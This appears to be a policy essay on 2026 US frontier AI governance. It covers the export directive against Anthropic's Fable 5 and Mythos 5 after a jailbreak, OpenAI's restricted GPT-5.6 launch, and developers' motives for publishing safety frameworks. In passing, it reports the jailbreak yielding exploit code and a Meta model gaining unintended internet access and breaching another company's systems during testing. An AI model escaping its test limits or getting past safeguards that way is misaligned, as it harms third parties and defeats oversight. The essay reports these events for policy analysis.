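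The order's clause on licensing only prevents anyone from reading the section it appears in as authority for a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. It doesn't stop an agency from imposing one under another law, so it is weaker than the explicit ban on mandatory licensing that Tech Policy Press takes it to be. A later section preserves all of agencies' existing statutory powers, and another denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those statutory powers.

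Even before that, within days of the order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

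On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model without a licence from his department, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick cited export-control law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by News Times, 2026).

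The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this idea to the use of an AI model, so a German student needed a licence in Boston as well as in Berlin, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

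Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the company would comply but disagreed with the decision. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, but they had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the software flaws it had exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled models for this kind of weakness, no frontier developer could release anything. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a fair process set out in statute.

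*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, confirmed that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a strong argument if the tests were fair, because a jailbreak matters much less when it only gives people what they can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

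### What the government said it had asked for

Sacks, who was no longer the AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post on X on Saturday, June 13. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* identifies him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that the government had issued the export control reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

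Anthropic's published statements do not mention this demand or a refusal. The most detailed account of its side comes from an unnamed person familiar with the company, who spoke to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. This person said that officials did demand a fix or a withdrawal, but had given no earlier sign that they saw Fable 5 as a threat to national security. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* gives the same figure, also from unnamed sources.

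If that figure is right, the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Both include an ultimatum, but they differ on whether Anthropic had a real chance to meet it. Anthropic eventually fixed the jailbreak by training a new safety classifier during about two weeks of work with the government. It seems unlikely that it could have done that in an hour and a half, so its only practical choice that Friday was probably whether to withdraw the model. Sacks may be right that Amodei refused to withdraw it, but it is less plausible that he refused to fix the flaw, since Anthropic later did so.

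Herrera and Nolan's account of how Amazon's finding reached the White House also relies on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. They said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

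Jeffrey Kessler was asked about the call at a House hearing in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler's answer and the story about the call can both be true, since officials could have heard about the jailbreak from Jassy and then assessed it, though they would have had about a day. No public document shows what they assessed or what they found.

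Another account of the government's aims implies that fixing the jailbreak would not have been enough. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays this account and concludes that officials meant to take Fable 5 away from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available.

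According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic over the first Mythos model, which it had begun sharing with selected organisations in April. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

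### The dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected a less technical motive, because the Trump administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The government had never before applied that label to an American business. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In October 2025, Sacks had also accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would favour it.

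Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. The restrictions on OpenAI later in June are some evidence against pure hostility, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on June 17. But the government asked OpenAI to limit a model that had not yet come out, whereas it gave Anthropic a legal order, backed by criminal penalties, about a product that people were already using. The timing of the two launches explains part of that difference, and bad relations quite possibly explain some of the rest.

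### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review took place. The government can therefore use these letters quickly in an emergency, but few people have to agree before it does.

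The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the legal basis for Lutnick's order. The regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people and organizations from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. Lutnick also cited a statute that lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the case better.

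The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Claude gets an answer but doesn't see the model's weights, design or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

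The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules don't count sharing the running version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the chance of slow and difficult copying isn't enough to make sharing software a deemed export, it probably shouldn't be enough for an AI model. The order was easier to justify where it covered foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

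Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on June 23. Members of Congress had also begun asking questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated June 18 and from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the directive an apparently significant new use of export-control powers. The government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

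### How the two models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, in another letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and could let its own foreign staff use it. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had appropriate safeguards in place, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

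So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because officials could check a short list of organisations, but not hundreds of millions of people.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would reach the wrong hands). The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 was back online on July 1, just under three weeks after it went offline.

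Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only low-risk material. It says that this is what happened in the Amazon jailbreak. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on the model that the government had forced off the market. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account, because CAISI had reportedly been told to keep its evaluations private.

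Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the testers. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic describes the security standard it wants to develop with the government and other companies as voluntary, and some of the cooperation began before the directive. But the company agreed to these terms while it was trying to get its two best models back on sale.

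The dispute was harder to settle because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. A high score could give officials a reason to act that a developer would find hard to dismiss.

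### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed the main point on June 26, saying that customers would need government clearance to use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

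About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Cybersecurity News quotes an internal memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The outlet adds that Lutnick had reportedly advised OpenAI not to launch without approval from several agencies.

Under the executive order, developers and officials were expected to choose the early partners together, but for GPT-5.6 the government had the final say over each customer. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI was complying with a request, not a legal order. But Lutnick had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

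*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the talks led to many changes. During the 13-day limited preview, OpenAI had needed the government's permission for every customer, which was effectively a form of licensing.

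OpenAI said during the preview that it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models. OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). They disliked having officials decide case by case.

### Officials keep export controls in reserve

At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government had any authority to make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order. He also said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

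The framework is still voluntary, but after Kessler's answer, a developer that declines to join knows that the government may restrict its model under export-control law. The executive order allows this because it leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

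Meta was the one large developer that had still not signed a testing agreement. It had released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, in April. On June 24, The Next Web (2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that a Meta spokesperson expected the company to sign soon. Meta had more reason to sign after the Fable directive than it had in May. In the first week of August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test and breached another company's systems (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported similar incidents.

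### The unpublished framework

The executive order's 60-day period for designing the framework ended on August 1. On August 4, several large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went to Washington to review the framework, which was still a draft. The White House had no plans to publish it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Forlini reports that only companies selected for the voluntary process would learn the details.

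There is a good case for keeping part of the vetting secret. The order calls for classified benchmarks, and if the government published its hacking tests, attackers could learn what it worries about and developers could train their models to pass. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because the government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it without revealing the test questions. A small developer outside the process may not know what would make its model a covered one, and smaller laboratories are unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan's article. Customers who depend on a model also can't find out what might interrupt their access to it.

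### The White House Accord

The next public step required much less of the companies. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the 308-word text, the companies agree to maintain internal controls, engage an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Associated Press treats the accord as a form of self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

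The Accord doesn't replace the vetting that began in May, because auditing a company's controls doesn't test its model. The Accord is also voluntary, so it can't take away the Commerce Department's powers under export-control law. Congress could limit those powers or replace them with a clearer one, but had not done so by December 2026.

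## Why companies publish their own safety standards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before any law required one. A framework takes money to write and follow, and critics can hold the company to what it promises. The companies have publicly explained why they think publishing is worth it. They also have private reasons, and economists who study other industries have worked out when such reasons are strong enough to make a company publish.

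### The case for transparency first

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument at most length in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might act dangerously by itself, but much less clear what form these dangers would take, how to test for them and what would reduce them. He argues that a law written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the main risks.

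Amodei relies on two older ideas about regulation. The first, which he links to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, which is a reason to wait before writing rules. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, so regulators shouldn't wait too long. As a compromise, he proposed that developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write precise rules. Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois on these grounds, though Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

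Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. A journalist's commentary in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* similarly predicted in February 2025 that any law passed then would soon be outdated.

Companies have revised their safety standards at a pace few legislatures could match. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Google DeepMind's first framework as "exploratory" and the research behind it as "nascent". Sixteen months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third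 version, which added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. Being able to revise standards quickly lets companies replace outdated tests, but it also lets them drop promises that have become inconvenient.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also say that publishing adds to shared knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices". At Google DeepMind, Dragan and her colleagues hoped that sharing their approach would help developers agree on standards for evaluating later models.

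Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, since they hold the weights and the training records and run most of the tests, but they may still not know enough to judge the risks. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. This uncertainty is a good reason not to write one test into a statute, and a reason to doubt that the developer should be the only judge.

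Disclosure has produced less evidence for later rules than Anthropic hoped. The company expected that finding a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, which left it with what it calls a "weak external case" for action. Legislators did use the companies' documents as a model for the law, as Anthropic intended. Its October 2024 paper *The case for targeted regulation* called such policies a "prototype" for regulation and said they were no substitute for it. The paper also conceded that outsiders couldn't verify whether a company followed its policy, and that a company could declare very weak practices.

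### Law, staff, rivals and lawsuits

These public arguments may be sincere and still leave out some of the reasons.

Legal duty is the easiest motive to establish now that SB 53 is in force, but it can't explain why companies published safety standards in 2023, or why some now publish more than the law requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company that expects this pressure has a reason to want a law that also binds its rivals.

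A published standard also affects the company's own staff. Anthropic calls its policy a "forcing function", meaning that if a launch depends on certain safeguards, managers have to fund them and engineers have to finish them. It says that to comply, its security, interpretability and testing teams had to hire faster, and it developed better classifiers against weapons requests. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is fairly good evidence because it names specific work, and users can see that the classifiers exist. A private rule might have achieved some of this, but a public one is more embarrassing to break, and employees can compare it with what they see at work. Under the current policy, at least 200 employees receive each final risk report without redactions.

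Anthropic also wanted to influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It counts as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before the AI summit in Seoul, and *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that the company had been rushing to meet that date and would publish something stronger later. Governments were pressing all the developers for commitments at the time, so it is hard to tell how much Google DeepMind was following Anthropic and how much it was responding to that pressure.

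Publication has a more specific use when a promise depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if a careful developer stops alone. Anthropic therefore makes some of its commitments conditional. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Publishing this promise allows rivals to respond to it, though they have little reason to do so unless they believe it.

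Companies may publish safety standards partly to protect themselves from liability, but the evidence for this is indirect. A company can cite its compliance with a published standard to argue in court that it took reasonable care, though the other side can also use any breach against it. In an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief of global affairs asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He also warned against a liability regime that would push small developers out of California. OpenAI evidently wanted its voluntary commitments to count toward legal compliance, but the letter doesn't show that it made them because it feared lawsuits.

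### Would customers pay for safety?

A developer might also publish its safety standards to attract customers and investors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) speculates that the request could help OpenAI show investors and regulators that it favours safe development. Economic theory gives a better idea of when this motive should be strong.

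Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers may reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose five developers have safety quality of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers will pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and they can't see a developer's quality unless it shows them proof. If all five stay silent, buyers pay each the average, 50. The developer at 90 can get a higher price by disclosing. Once it does, the average for the other four falls to 40, and the developer at 70 faces the same choice.

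| Developers still silent | Price each gets | Best one's return if it discloses for free | Best one's return if disclosure costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90, so it discloses | 65, so it discloses |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70, so it discloses | 45, so it discloses |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50, so it discloses | 25, so it stays silent |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30, so it discloses | |
| 10 | 10 | 10, so it gains nothing | |

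If disclosure is free, every developer except the worst discloses, and buyers can infer the quality of the last one from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If disclosure costs 25, only the top two disclose, and buyers can't tell the other three apart. The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. If they expected a developer worth 50 to them to disclose, they would pay silent firms only 20, so that developer would disclose and keep 25 after the cost.

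Competition doesn't necessarily increase disclosure. In the model of Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), where disclosure is costly, two competing sellers disclose only at a higher quality than they would as a cartel. Incomplete disclosure is common enough that why unravelling fails is the first theoretical question in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

Unravelling also requires disclosures to be true. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* states that antifraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers honest. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which helps with plain facts, such as whether a test took place. It helps much less with a judgement that a model would give a novice little assistance with a weapon, because customers can't check that judgement and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it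 false.

Sellers must also know their own quality. If some don't, low-quality sellers can stay silent and pass as uninformed, a result that *Certification Design with Common Values* credits to Dye (1985). Anthropic's ambiguous biology results suggest that a silent developer could plausibly claim not to know how dangerous its model is. A developer could even avoid finding out by testing less thoroughly. Buyers must be aware of the danger too. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that a monopolist becomes less likely to disclose a product's possible harms as the share of unaware consumers grows.

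The most serious problem is that much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. A firm that buys a model to write software benefits from the software, but if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, nearly all the victims will be other people. Suppose buyers in the example care about only a tenth of the harm, so that they value the five developers' safety at 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The safest developer then gains only 4 from disclosing, instead of 40, so a disclosure cost of 5 would keep all five silent.

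Customer demand therefore probably explains little of what companies publish about catastrophic risk. It better explains why they publish results on reliability and ordinary faults, which customers notice. Anthropic seems to agree, since it writes that work on its safety roadmap can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

### Getting ahead of the law

Companies may also publish standards to head off stricter regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this motive using environmental policy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money organising and campaigning for a law. If the companies have already done enough, citizens don't find the campaign worthwhile.

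Suppose the public would gain 100 from a strict law, and campaigning for it would cost 40. Voluntary measures worth 60 to the public are then enough to prevent the campaign. If a scandal makes campaigning easier and the cost falls to 10, the companies have to offer 90. Both sides can end up better off by avoiding the cost of a political fight. The economists found some support for the theory in American data on toxic chemical releases, which companies cut more when growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely.

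The theory fits AI in part. The White House commitments and the first frameworks came in 2023, when politicians had started to take an interest in regulating AI. The next year, OpenAI opposed California's stricter bill in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and said it supported federal regulation. In the post accompanying Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. Both times, OpenAI wanted the rules to come from the federal government, which hadn't passed any.

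The theory also predicts that companies will promise less when the threat of regulation fades. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, one company would struggle to meet the policy's highest requirements alone, and there was an "anti-regulatory political climate". By the last, Anthropic meant that it couldn't count on governments to make all companies act together, which is different from no longer fearing regulation. Either motive could lead to a weaker promise, so an outsider couldn't tell from the change alone which one was behind it.

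Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks more like an attempt to shape regulation than to prevent it. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from those companies and makes stricter rules less urgent for a while.

### What companies hold back

Companies that favour transparency still withhold a good deal of information. In a June 2023 comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) argued for more transparency about evaluations, except for intellectual property and confidential information. Its current policy lists legal obligations (such as export controls and contracts), trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as the main reasons for redacting a risk report, and explicitly allows for others.

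Companies have the strongest case for withholding a passage when it would help an attacker. They also have reason to protect trade secrets, because a description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. But these two reasons don't justify everything that companies leave out. For example, it is hard to see how knowing the number of experts who took part in a test would help an attacker or a competitor.

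Legal exposure also gives companies a reason to disclose less, though they have little incentive to mention it. If a developer writes that its staff worried about a danger before release, a victim's lawyer may later quote the passage in court. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and tort law already apply to AI companies, according to a Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI*. If she is right, this risk exists even without new legislation, and laws that require disclosure have to overcome it.

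### Do the largest companies gain from the rules?

Critics say established developers support regulation because it protects them from competitors. The Los Angeles Times columnist writes that the industry welcomes regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed", and his main example is the White House Accord, which has no role for government oversight. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

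OpenAI's August 2026 request to tighten SB 53 is a good test of the charge. The company had lobbied against the California law in 2025. A month after the Hugging Face breach, it asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to keep stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat", because newer developers would have to pay for the same staff, technology and internal reviews.

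The companies reply that the main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane's letter had also asked California to spare startups. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations at Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". This is a good answer for startups but a weaker one for mid-sized competitors, which may grow past the threshold before they have large compliance teams. In 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, which would have covered more of these mid-sized companies.

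Kimura also said that the safeguards may be both necessary and commercially advantageous. OpenAI's proposal supports his point. It would remove a disadvantage for OpenAI, which has already paid for its safeguards, but it would also address a gap in the law, since SB 53 quite possibly didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. A company's benefit from a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

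The charge is stronger when a rule would fall mainly on competitors. Cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of them come from China. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best of them were a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to call for slower development, though she also thinks their safety concerns are real. Open-weight models carry a particular risk because anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. But OpenAI's own proposal to California would require it to pay for monitoring, whereas restrictions on open-weight models would cost it very little. Legislators should therefore ask for more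 independent evidence before they accept a developer's case for such restrictions.

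## The case for mandatory testing under law

Customers give developers little reason to disclose catastrophic risks, and laws such as SB 53 mostly hold each developer to promises it wrote itself. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress to require outside testing of the most capable models. If a model did badly, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block it, while OpenAI wanted the developer to keep the final decision.

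Amodei supported disclosure laws while the dangers were still unclear, but he now wants binding rules because "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. It found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the summary Anthropic published with his essay.

That is strong evidence about hacking, but the essay gives less evidence of other dangers. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI systems acting by themselves "may not be far behind". The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July have since strengthened the second claim, but Anthropic's biology results are still ambiguous. He argues for acting anyway because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he expects AI to become far more powerful in that time.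 If he is right about the pace, a legislature that waits for proof of a biological danger will probably pass its law too late.

Amodei would regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit their models to technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants the law to limit the blocking power to a few named risks and to guard against political favouritism. He published the proposal in an essay on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's directive against Fable 5. LawAI argues that the directive amounted to a licensing regime and made federal legislation urgent, whether or not it was wise.

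### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic (2026) turned the argument into proposed rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. The rules would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, which the state laws also count) to train and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

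The computing threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory whose low revenue would exempt it from most of the duties in SB 53. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, so it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. But as long as the revenue and spending condition stands, a small company with a cheap and dangerous model would be outside the rules.

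Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up the first three. Anthropic chose these because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. OpenAI's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Reports and outside evaluators

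Much of what Anthropic wants developers to publish resembles what the states already require. Each developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify to the agency every year that it had done so. It would also report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one had happened.

The risk reports would go beyond state law. Developers would publish one at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. These reports would be public, whereas California's officials receive summaries of internal risk in confidence. Anthropic also proposes a useful standard for redactions: readers of the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to readers of the full one.

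Anthropic's framework would require system cards less often than California's SB 53, which requires a report with each new frontier model. The framework would require one only if the new model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about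 how the developer had treated it.

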